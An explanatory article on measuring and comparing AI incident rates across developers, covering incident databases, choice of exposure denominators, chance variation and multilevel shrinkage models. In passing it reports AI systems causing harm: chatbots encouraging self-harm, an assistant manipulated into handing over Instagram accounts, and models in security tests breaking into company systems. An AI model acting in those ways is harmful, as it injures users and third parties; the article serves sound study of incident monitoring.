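# Comparing AI Incident Rates Across Developers and Deployment Volumes with Multilevel Models

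## Why do incident counts alone not show which developer is safer?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. For example, a car on Autopilot drives into a truck, or a chatbot invents court cases and a lawyer cites them in a filing. Public databases collect such events, mostly from the news, and their editors name the developer (the organisation that built the system) where they can. An incident rate divides the number of incidents by exposure, the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Comparing rates across developers is a statistical problem familiar to medical researchers, who compare hospitals by patient outcomes. The main tool is the multilevel model, a regression that estimates a separate effect for each developer while using data from the other developers to inform each estimate.

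Most published comparisons report only counts. *Alleged Developers*, a page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, covers incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most often reported. OpenAI has the largest share of these at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. Almost half of all reported incidents have no known developer. The ten probably include "unknown" as an entry, since otherwise the other eight developers would average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, whose text gives no newer shares.

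These figures do not rank developers by safety, and even the ranking by count depends on the source, because this tally and the two below have three different leaders. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and linked them to the organisations that provided or deployed the systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is first on its list and OpenAI is second. An older, undated chart by Surfshark, a vendor of privacy software, put Facebook first with 48 incidents, followed by Tesla with 40, OpenAI with 39, Google with 33 and Amazon with 24.

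Counts by developer also leave out the half of incidents with no named developer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos, and that about half of the incidents were intentional. Someone who loses money to a faked celebrity advert rarely learns which generator produced it. The developers of these generators may therefore have many incidents that were never attributed to them.

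### Where the counts come from

The AI Incident Database is a catalogue of harms and near harms that editors compile from news reports and public submissions. Its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is also curated by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news articles into events and lists about 19,700 incidents and hazards. The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, risk and severity, and adds no events of its own.

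These collections overlap only partly. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged the duplicates, and 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents appeared only in the OECD monitor.

The record also depends on what editors happen to look into. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database gained 148 entries, including a cluster from Kosovo that was added because one editor, Atherton, noticed some election deepfakes and then worked backwards through the local press. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms involved a particular country or company.

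### What a count mixes together

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list three things that a raw count confounds: how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how much exposure there is, and how likely an incident is to get noticed and reported. The kind of use belongs on the list as well. For one developer,

expected count = sum over kinds of use of (exposure × incident rate × reporting probability)

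and chance then moves the actual count above or below that expectation. A developer with a large count may have a high incident rate. It may also just have many users, or users who do risky things, or journalists who follow it closely.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, if use grows faster than incidents do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the United States had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every other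 chatbot. With that uncertainty included, the model put only 59% of the weight on "more use, less harm per use". The rate also depends on which measure of use is chosen as the denominator, and for chatbots the right choice is far from obvious.

Incident counts give equal weight to incidents from different kinds of use. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists a dispute over a voice resembling Scarlett Johansson's, malware that criminals wrote with ChatGPT, and an allegation that the chatbot helped a gunman plan a mass shooting, each as one incident. Its *Tesla* page likewise counts a fatal crash as one incident and some factory robots that worked badly as another. Weighting incidents by severity could address this, but only if raters agree on how severe each incident is. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently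 rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random scoring would give.

Reporting also varies between developers, partly because some publish their own failures, which raises their incident counts. For example, several entries on the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page exist because Anthropic disclosed the event.

### How much chance can do

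Imagine a developer whose systems, users and press coverage stay exactly the same from year to year, and who should expect nine incidents a year. The actual number will still vary. If incidents happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

and the standard deviation, the typical distance between the actual count and the expected one, is √μ. For nine incidents that is three. This developer would land between 4 and 15 in about 96 years out of 100, and neither a year with 5 incidents nor a year with 13 would be remarkable. A newspaper could report a safety crisis after the one and a turnaround after the other, and nothing would have happened. Larger counts are steadier in proportion: the standard deviation is a third of 9 but only a thirtieth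 of 900.

The variance of the difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). In the Surfshark chart, Facebook's 48 and Google's 33 differ by 15, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(48 + 33) = 9. The gap is therefore 1.7 standard deviations, and statisticians usually want about two before they treat a difference as more than chance. Among the four companies below Facebook, only Amazon, with 24, has a clearly lower count. Tesla's 40 and OpenAI's 39 are too close to rank.

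This is a lower limit on how much counts vary by chance, because real incidents cluster. Two of Anthropic's entries have the same date in July 2026 and come from cybersecurity tests with the same outside firm, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Another entry is a single audit that found ten chatbots repeating Russian disinformation, and it counts against each chatbot's developer.

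### Two questions about developers and volume

Even with better data and a way to allow for chance, there are two separate questions to answer. The first is whether one developer is safer than another at equal deployment volume and equal case mix, meaning the same blend of users, tasks and settings. The second is whether incident rates change as deployment grows. The first question matters to someone choosing between two chatbots, while the second matters to someone predicting what happens when the number of AI agents grows tenfold, who may not care which developers built them.

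It is not obvious which way growth should push the rate. The case for a falling rate starts with learning. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that he founded the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation, which became safe by analysing its accidents, and more use gives a developer more failures to learn from. Revenue from users also pays for safety teams. And volume brings rare situations to light. If one conversation in ten million triggers some fault, a developer with a million conversations a month will meet it about once a year, and one with a billion will meet it a hundred times a month and can hardly miss it. (Until somebody fixes the fault, the two have the same incident rate, though the small developer's record looks clean in most months.)

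All of this assumes that developers learn, but McGregor gives a reason to doubt it. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand written records of harms in court, so the companies best placed to study their failures have a motive not to write them down.

Growth could also raise the rate. A popular system is a more rewarding target because a trick that works on it works on everyone who uses it. In spring 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts, and presumably they targeted it because Meta had deployed it so widely. Oversight can also fall behind as use grows. OpenAI says its systems flagged chats by the later suspect in a February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia before the attack. By its account, the company reviewed the chats and banned the account, but saw no credible and imminent threat and did not alert the police. More users mean more such judgements,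 and the developer has to hire more reviewers to keep up, though nothing suggests that workload decided this case.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates competing AI providers, with each provider's chance of an incident per round proportional to 0.3 + 1.5 × its market share. This factor is 0.45 at a 10% share and 0.90 at 40%, so a provider with four times the market share is twice as likely to have an incident. The larger provider has more incidents, but fewer relative to its size. The researchers had to assume this formula, so the result is not evidence about real developers.

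Actual incident trends can be interpreted in opposite ways. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly counts from the Stanford AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than safety assurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, concludes that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. Both sets of numbers can be right. The yearly count grew 2.4-fold over those two years, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, according to figures from Mengesha and colleagues. The insurance study concedes that its incident index is weak, since it combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits. Even a falling incident rate for the whole industry would not show that growth makes a developer safer, because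 all developers' models may have improved in the same years.

### Confounding, logarithms and grouped data

Even if larger developers had lower incident rates, growth might not be the reason. Users may leave a developer after a scandal and move to one with a good record, so that better safety leads to higher volume. Or money may increase both volume and safety, because a rich developer can afford free access for millions of people and a big safety team. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. It influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can create or hide an association between them.

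Case mix, meaning the share of conversations devoted to each task, also confounds comparisons between developers. In an invented example, two developers each have 10 million conversations and the same incident rates for each task, 1 per million for help with writing and 10 per million for health advice. The first has 9 million writing conversations and 1 million about health, so it expects 9 + 10 = 19 incidents. The second has 1 million writing conversations and 9 million about health, so it expects 1 + 90 = 91. Their overall rates are 1.9 and 9.1 per million, even though they are equally safe on each task.

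Models of incident rates work with the logarithm of the rate (the natural logarithm, to base e), for the practical reason that influences on a rate tend to multiply. Doubling a rate adds 0.69 to its logarithm whether the rate was high or low, and division turns into subtraction:

log(rate) = log(incidents) − log(exposure)

In the self-harm estimates, the logarithm of the count rose by 0.51 and that of exposure by 1.10, so the logarithm of the rate fell by 0.59. This means the rate was multiplied by 0.55. The standard deviation of a log rate due to chance is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the count, whatever the exposure. For nine incidents it is 0.33, so two standard deviations in either direction change the rate by a factor of nearly two.

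Incident data are also grouped by developer. Each developer contributes records from several quarters or products, and these resemble one another more than they resemble another developer's because they share staff, training methods and company policy. Eight quarters from one developer therefore provide less information about developers in general than one quarter from each of eight developers. However, repeated records let an analyst compare a growing developer with its own past. This controls for anything about the developer that stays constant over the period, unlike a comparison of large developers with small ones.

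## What should incidents be divided by?

The choice of exposure measure can reverse the ranking of two developers. Suppose that A and B have these figures for the same year:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 60 |
| Users | 100 million | 40 million |
| Messages | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| Incidents per million users | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per billion messages | 10 | 20 |

Per user, A's rate is a third higher. Per message, B's rate is twice as high. Both calculations are correct. A's users send 200 messages each and B's send 75, and

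incidents per user = incidents per message × messages per user

so A's heavier use more than cancels out its lower rate per message. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. The standard deviation of the difference between the two log rates is about √(1/200 + 1/60) = 0.15, whichever measure goes underneath. A's excess per user is 0.29 on the log scale, or two standard deviations, and B's excess per message is 0.69, or nearly five.

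More data would not settle which developer is safer, because incidents per message and incidents per user measure different things. The rate per message suits someone who needs a fixed number of answers. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child may care more about the rate per user, if the child is likely to use each product as much as its typical user does. The rate per message is usually better for judging how safely a system behaves, because how long people talk to it is partly up to them. But a developer can also design its chatbot to keep people talking, and dividing by the extra messages then makes the chatbot look safer.

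### Users, messages and tokens

User counts are the easiest denominator to find. They measure how many people a system could harm, but not how often each person is exposed to that risk. OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

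The two totals cover different products. OpenAI's also includes users of its coding agent, Codex, and of ChatGPT Work, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила про рекордний рубіж у 1 мільярд активних користувачів* (2026), while Google's covers one app. Google's total is monthly, whereas the 900 million users that OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 were weekly. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Companies also release these figures irregularly, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, so analysts often have to interpolate to estimate exposure for a particular quarter.

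The amount of use per user also varies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If the risk per message stayed constant, incidents per user in that group would rise by half in six months even though the product was as safe as before.

Messages are closer to the events that cause harm. However, Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* lists only one recent total from OpenAI, more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Google (2025) announced that queries to the Gemini app had tripled in a quarter, but a growth factor cannot serve as a denominator. Messages are also a poor denominator for some harms. In several of the suicides that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies, the person had confided in the chatbot over thousands of messages. Dividing by messages treats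 each one as a separate opportunity for harm, but the danger may have come from the length of the conversation. Dividing by conversations would avoid this problem, but it would count a one-line question as much as a months-long exchange.

Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. Unlike user counts, token counts include use by other companies' software, which reaches a model through the developer's API (application programming interface). Google's API customers used 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and about 22 billion in July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By October 2026 they used nearly 32 billion, as Rijo reports. Over the same year, the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to 1 billion. If Google's incidents had doubled in that time, they would have risen by 30% per app user and fallen by 56% per API token.

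Tokens are a poor measure for comparing developers because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering. If one model uses 500 tokens per medical question and another uses 5,000, and both give bad answers equally often, the second model's rate per token is a tenth of the first's. Token totals also depend on which services are counted. In October 2025 Google processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its services, according to Chrome Unboxed, while its API traffic came to about 0.3 quadrillion. Much of the rest may be AI text in search results, which few people would consider chatbot use. A few heavy users may also account for much of the total. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of ChatGPT's tokens come from such users.

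### Agent work, decisions and money

An AI agent can work for a day on one instruction with little supervision, so hours worked or tasks completed measure the opportunity for harm more closely than the number of messages does. For Codex, OpenAI has instead published the number of weekly users (over 2 million in early 2026).

Neither hours nor tasks are stable units. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. If the tasks people delegate lengthened at that pace, the average task would be eight times as long after a year. Even if the risk per hour stayed constant, the incident rate per task would then rise eightfold. Dividing by hours avoids this problem, but a faster model takes more actions per hour and so has more chances to do damage.

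Where AI screens job applicants or loan requests, the natural unit is the automated decision. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but this measures only the share of companies using the software, not the number of automated decisions. Employers do not have to disclose when AI takes part in screening, vendors do not report volumes, and no regulator counts the decisions. Santoro thinks self-driving cars, where incidents can be divided by miles driven, are the only easy case.

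Revenue is a flawed substitute for usage, although companies and investors track it closely and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* provides a database of developers' revenue. Free use brings in little revenue but can still cause incidents. OpenAI had about 18 weekly users for every subscriber in early 2026, so incidents per dollar of subscription revenue would look far worse for OpenAI than for a developer with the same safety record and few free users.

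Prices also distort the measure. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 range, by 80%. A customer who kept using it as before would spend a fifth as much, so the incident rate per dollar would be five times as high. Price differences between countries have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. If the Chinese firms' models get more than a tenth as much use, which seems likely given their lower prices, a rate per dollar makes those firms look worse than they are.

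### Counting only the use that could go wrong

Most messages could never have led to the harm in question. A request to fix a spreadsheet, for example, would not lead to a dangerous drug dose. Epidemiologists deal with this by counting only the population at risk, so the denominator for a prostate cancer rate excludes women. The equivalent for AI is exposure at risk, meaning the conversations, tasks or decisions in which the harm could have occurred.

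Suppose a chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers in 1 million conversations about drug doses. If its developer then launches a coding product that adds 99 million conversations and no dangerous answers, the rate over all conversations falls from 100 per million to 1 per million, although the answers about drug doses are no safer. The rate over conversations about drug doses stays at 100 per million.

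Mengesha and colleagues propose fixing the denominator in advance by writing a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity, the risk event and the timeframe. One of their questions is how many wrongful arrests result from misidentification (the risk event) per calendar year (the timeframe) among people arrested by state or local police in the United States (the subject) on the basis of a facial recognition lead (the opportunity). The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure. If the opportunity were every search police run with the software, the same wrongful arrests would give a much lower rate. To compare developers, an analyst would ask the question separately for each developer's software.

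The question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenage suicides in which a chatbot assisted. A search of the incident databases would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as suicides by adults or attempts that the person survived.

Once the question is fixed, exposure is estimated from the best evidence available. An official record is preferred, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, no estimate is given.

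Mengesha and colleagues use the method to compare two years, which tolerates some errors in exposure. If an estimate of exposure is always half the true figure, its growth is still correct. Comparing two developers requires the proportional error to be the same for both, which is much less plausible when one counts weekly users of several products and the other counts monthly users of one app. For chatbots, they assume with 95% confidence that the true exposure lies within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate. If two developers' exposures are each independently uncertain by that much, the ratio of their incident rates is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8, before accounting for chance variation in the incident counts. Such errors can also create a false volume effect, because overestimating a developer's exposure makes it look both bigger and safer.

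Deliberate harm is the hardest case because attackers do not report their failed attempts. To study AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues used Verizon's yearly breach reports. Of the security incidents at large firms in those reports, about 87% were confirmed data breaches in one year and 96% in the next. Attackers surely succeed less often than that. These firms probably call in outside investigators mainly after a breach, so failed attacks rarely enter the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues decided that the evidence could not support a trend.

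### Three denominators in one hospital

Even with perfect records, the right unit may be a matter of judgement. Santoro describes three candidates for AI in medicine. The smallest is the inference, which is any output a model produces, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active.

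Suppose a hospital has 12 adverse events in a year with 4,000 encounters, 10,000 assisted decisions and 2 million inferences. Its rate is 3 per thousand encounters, 1.2 per thousand decisions or 6 per million inferences. If a rival developer's system recalculates each patient's risk score every hour instead of once a day, it makes 24 times as many inferences, so with the same 12 adverse events its rate per inference is 24 times lower.

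The assisted decision seems to be the best unit for comparing developers, because it is where AI affects care and because recalculating a score does not increase the count. Most electronic health records do not flag these decisions, although better logging could fix that. Encounters are easier to count from existing data, but counting them treats an encounter in which AI sorted the paperwork the same as one in which it suggested the diagnosis.

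Santoro also cautions that a rate of bad outcomes per assisted decision does not show that AI caused them, since ill patients have bad outcomes anyway. Testing this requires a comparison with care that did not use AI. He also wants denominators split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a system can work badly for one group even when its average is good.

### An index of incidents against usage

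The most ambitious attempt to put public incident and usage data together comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The company has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and evidence that AI is going wrong less often per use helps the case that insurers can cover it. It wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile. Since no single measure of AI harm or use was good enough, it averaged several:

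| Index | Series | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database | 1/4 |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures: notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation actions, and child-safety reports | 1/4 |
| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts and child-safety reports | 1/4 |
| Incidents | Lawsuits over generative AI (173 filed in 2023–2025) | 1/4 |
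| Usage | Monthly users of Gemini | 1/6 |
| Usage | Weekly users of ChatGPT | 1/6 |
| Usage | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 1/6 |
| Usage | Tokens processed, across providers | 1/6 |
| Usage | Companies' spending on model APIs | 1/3 |

The stated method divides each series by its 2023 value, so that each starts at 1, and then averages them. Spending counts double in the average to balance the consumer measures. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, which means incidents grew roughly 100% a year and usage roughly 350%. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

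To test whether one source drove the result, the company recalculated the ratio without each of the nine series in turn. Each time, the ratio ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. The company then left out every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 cases. It rose sharply when the company left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, largely because the only remaining incident data, the developers' own disclosures, has almost nothing for 2023.

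The 44 declines out of 45 are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 45 versions reuse the same nine series. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. Removing a series with a weight of one sixth can raise an average of positive numbers by at most a fifth, which here means from 19.3 to 23.1, but the appendix gives 33.6 for the usage index without ChatGPT's users. The likely cause is the missing 2023 data, since a series that begins in 2024 has no starting value and the analyst has to choose how to attach it to the others. The trend may well still be downward, but the 80% figure deserves little weight.

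In the appendix's comparison for OpenAI alone, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Moderation counts depend on how hard a company looks for violations, so the true rate of harm may have fallen faster than 12%. Still, the difference between 12% and 56% shows how much the measured improvement depends on the choice of numerator and denominator.

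The company acknowledges several limits. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical test. The usage index consists mostly of consumer measures, although the study is about agents in businesses, and failures inside companies seldom become public. News coverage probably misses more incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the decline, while better detection by developers would hide some of it. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, so it could fall while the worst incidents get worse.

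A more basic problem with using the index to compare developers is that it pools them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures go into the same average, and the denominator includes Google's users. The ratio could fall if every developer improved, or if one large developer improved while a small one got worse.

### What developers would have to publish

For a shared denominator, every developer would have to report the same quantity for the same months. For chatbots, this could be the number of conversations on free, paid and business plans, with API traffic listed separately. For agents, it could be both tasks started and hours run, since each corrects for a weakness of the other. Developers would also need to agree on definitions, such as when a conversation ends and whether an agent that starts ten helpers counts as one agent or eleven.

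Developers would also have to break the totals down by kind of use, so that analysts could count only the conversations in which an incident could happen. This works only if every developer sorts conversations the same way. For the same number of incidents, a developer whose software labels more conversations as risky has a larger denominator and so a lower incident rate.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of messages on each topic, from a sample covering July 2024 to September 2026. Multiplying these shares by a monthly message total for the same accounts would give the number of messages on each topic. For instance, if 4% of 2.5 billion daily messages were about health, that would be 100 million health messages a day. But the data leave out business accounts and Codex, where much of the agent work takes place.

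Even willing developers could not count all use of their models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Surveys can fill some of this gap and provide a check on the figures that developers publish. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,015 American adults in October 2026 and included a fictitious AI service among the options to catch careless answers.

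Surveys define a user the same way for every service, unlike the companies' own figures, but their estimates are imprecise for all but the largest services. In one survey wave from spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 3.0% of American adults had used Anthropic's Claude in the past week, with a 90% interval from 2.4% to 3.6%. An incident rate with this estimate as its denominator could be off by about a fifth in either direction and would cover only American adults.

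## How does a multilevel model separate a developer's record from chance?

The simplest model of incident counts assumes that every developer has the same incident rate. Let j stand for a developer and t for a period, such as a quarter. The incidents of developer j in period t then follow a Poisson distribution with this mean:

log(mean count_jt) = log(exposure_jt) + a

The constant a, which the analyst estimates, is the logarithm of the shared rate. If that rate is 2 incidents per unit of exposure, a is 0.69, and a developer with 20 units should expect 40 incidents. Statisticians call log(exposure_jt) an offset because they fix its coefficient at one instead of estimating it, so twice the exposure always means twice the expected incidents. (A volume term relaxes this assumption.)

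Under this model, only chance makes developers' rates differ. A multilevel model adds two other reasons:

log(mean count_jt) = log(exposure_jt) + a + u_j + v_jt

The developer effect u_j is the same in every period. The developer-by-period effect v_jt covers events that affect one developer in one period, such as a faulty update or a wave of attacks. Both add to the logarithm of the rate, so they multiply the rate. Relative to the typical rate, a u_j of 0.4 raises the developer's rate by 49% in every period, and a v_jt of −0.2 then lowers it by 18% in one period. The actual count varies around the resulting mean by Poisson chance.

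The model treats the developer effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance var(u), and the developer-by-period effects as draws from another with variance var(v). It estimates var(u) from all the developers, so each developer's data affects the estimates for the others. If most developers have similar rates, var(u) is small, and an extreme rate from a developer with few incidents is probably chance.

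The closest worked example comes from aviation. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, analyses 27,079 cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway. The model compares 565 American airports instead of developers, and measures exposure by the number of take-offs and landings. It also includes an effect for each year to account for changes that affect all airports at once. A model of AI incidents would need year effects too, because press interest in AI rises and falls for all developers together.

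### A lasting difference or a bad quarter

Suppose a developer's rate in one quarter is twice the typical rate, based on thousands of incidents, so Poisson chance hardly matters. The developer's rate may always be this high (u = 0.69, v = 0), or it may be an average developer that had a bad quarter (u = 0, v = 0.69). More incidents from the same quarter cannot distinguish these explanations, because they only make the estimate of u + v more precise. A second quarter helps because u carries over and v does not.

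The persistent share is the part of the variation in developers' underlying rates that lasts:

persistent share = var(u) / (var(u) + var(v))

The persistent share of the variance is var(u) / (var(u) + var(v)), where u is a developer's lasting difference from the typical log rate and v is the part that changes each quarter. This share equals the correlation between a developer's underlying log rates in two different quarters. If var(u) is 0.09 and var(v) is 0.16, the share is 0.36. Suppose a developer's underlying rate is twice the typical rate this quarter, which puts its log rate 0.69 above typical. The best guess for next quarter's log rate is then 0.36 × 0.69 = 0.25 above typical, or a rate about 28% above typical. Averaging over eight quarters divides var(v) by eight, which raises the persistent share to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.02) = 0.82.

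This fall towards the average after an extreme period is called regression to the mean, and it can make ineffective interventions look effective. The US Federal Aviation Administration flags an airfield location after three incursions in a calendar year. As Kolomiiets points out, some of the improvement that follows would have happened without any safety work. A regulator that audited AI developers after their worst quarters would probably see incident rates fall too, even if the audits had no effect.

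The calculation assumes that one quarter's v is unrelated to the next quarter's. That assumption may fail for AI, because a developer can keep a flawed AI model in service for a year. With only two years of data, the multilevel model would attribute part of that flaw's effect to a lasting trait of the developer.

### Shrinkage with four developers

The gamma-Poisson model makes the pull towards the average easy to calculate. It leaves out v_jt, so each developer has a single rate λ, and it assumes that these rates follow a gamma distribution, which is a flexible curve for positive numbers. Its density is proportional to

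λ^(s−1) × e^(−rλ)

where s and r set its shape and scale. The mean is s/r and the variance is s/r². If a developer has y incidents in E units of exposure, the Poisson probability of that count is proportional to λ^y × e^(−Eλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

λ^(s+y−1) × e^(−(r+E)λ)

This is another gamma density, with s + y in place of s and r + E in place of r. Its mean is therefore

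estimated rate = (s + incidents) / (r + exposure)

The result is the same as if every developer had started with s extra incidents in r extra units of exposure. It is also a weighted average of the developer's raw rate and the overall mean s/r, with a weight of exposure / (r + exposure) on the raw rate.

Suppose an analyst has estimated from a large group of developers that s = 4 and r = 2, which means an average rate of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Four of the developers have these records:

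| Developer | Incidents | Exposure | Raw rate | Weight on raw rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

Developer A has the highest raw rate, but developer B has the highest rate after shrinkage. A's rate comes from only two incidents. An average developer with A's exposure would have one incident on average, and would have two or more about 26% of the time. B had 60 incidents, when an average developer with the same exposure would have about 40, an excess of more than three standard deviations. Shrinkage barely changes B's rate because it is based on so much data.

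Under this model, there is still a 28% probability that A's true rate is higher than B's, so the switch does not prove that A is safer. C's clean record is also weak evidence, since an average developer would have no incidents in one unit of exposure about 14% of the time.

How far the estimates shrink depends on how much the developers' true rates differ. If the standard deviation of those rates were 2 instead of 1, with the same mean, s would be 1 and r would be 0.5. A's estimate would then be 3.0 and B's 2.98, so A's would again be slightly higher. The analyst has to estimate this standard deviation from the data, which is hard with few developers.

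Shrinkage also assumes that the developers are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010) caution in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings* that shrinkage can give misleading results when groups truly differ. A maker of self-driving cars and a maker of companion chatbots are not exchangeable, so pulling their rates towards a common average would make little sense. The analyst could instead fit separate models for the two industries or add a term for product type.

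### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

The raw rates in the table come from no pooling, which estimates each developer's rate from its own data alone. This gives C an estimated rate of zero based on only one unit of exposure. Complete pooling gives all four developers the same rate, 92 incidents divided by 41.5 units, or 2.2, even though B had twice as many incidents as D in the same exposure. The multilevel model's estimates lie between the two, so statisticians call its approach partial pooling.

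In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tested pooling on 648 crashes involving Waymo's self-driving cars in four cities. The groups here are cities, all served by one developer. Jang left out each city in turn, fitted the models to the other three and measured how well they predicted the missing city's crashes. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual count, so scores closer to zero are better. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133 in total, and a multilevel model with city effects scored −28.

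In Jang's test, partial pooling outperformed complete pooling, not "no pooling" as the abstract says. The test does not show that shrunk rates are more accurate than raw ones, because the missing city had no data of its own to shrink. The multilevel model did better largely because it allowed for differences between cities, and so gave reasonable probabilities to a wide range of counts. A better test for ranking developers would use each developer's earlier record to predict its incidents the next year.

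### The same formula in insurance

Actuaries found this kind of weighting decades ago, when they had to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. In credibility theory, as Bühlmann formulated it in 1967 and he and Straub extended it in 1970, a customer's own record gets the weight

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the customer's exposure. K is the average variance within customers' records, per unit of exposure, divided by the variance between customers. In the gamma-Poisson model, chance gives a variance of s/r per unit of exposure and the variance between developers is s/r². Dividing the first by the second leaves r, so K is r and the two formulas are identical.

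Drug safety researchers use a version that needs no exposure data. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes DuMouchel's Gamma Poisson Shrinker, which compares observed reports with the number expected if every drug had the same mix of side effects. If seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and a drug has 800 diagnoses, the expected number of seizures is eight. AI incident databases could support the same calculation, by developer and type of harm. However, it can only show that a developer's mix of harms is unusual, so a developer with three times the normal rate of every harm would not stand out.

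Jang also calculated credibility weights for the four cities. Austin had 74 crashes in about 7 million miles, or 10.2 per million, but its weight was only 0.12, which pulled its estimated rate down to 6.1. This shrinkage is surprisingly strong, because the Poisson standard deviation for a count of 74 is only about 12%. The weight is low because Jang measured how much rates varied within each city, across quarters and software versions, instead of assuming that Poisson chance was the only source of variation.

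### When counts vary more than chance allows

Overdispersion means that counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, in which a count with mean μ has

variance = μ + μ²/φ

A smaller φ means more extra variation, and a very large φ makes the model nearly Poisson. Kolomiiets estimates φ at 2.99 for the airports. If φ were also about 3 for a developer with nine expected incidents a year, the variance would be 9 + 81/3 = 36 and the standard deviation would be 6, twice the Poisson value. For a developer with 900 expected incidents, the standard deviation would be about 520 instead of 30, so a large count would give a much less precise estimate of the developer's underlying rate than under the Poisson model.

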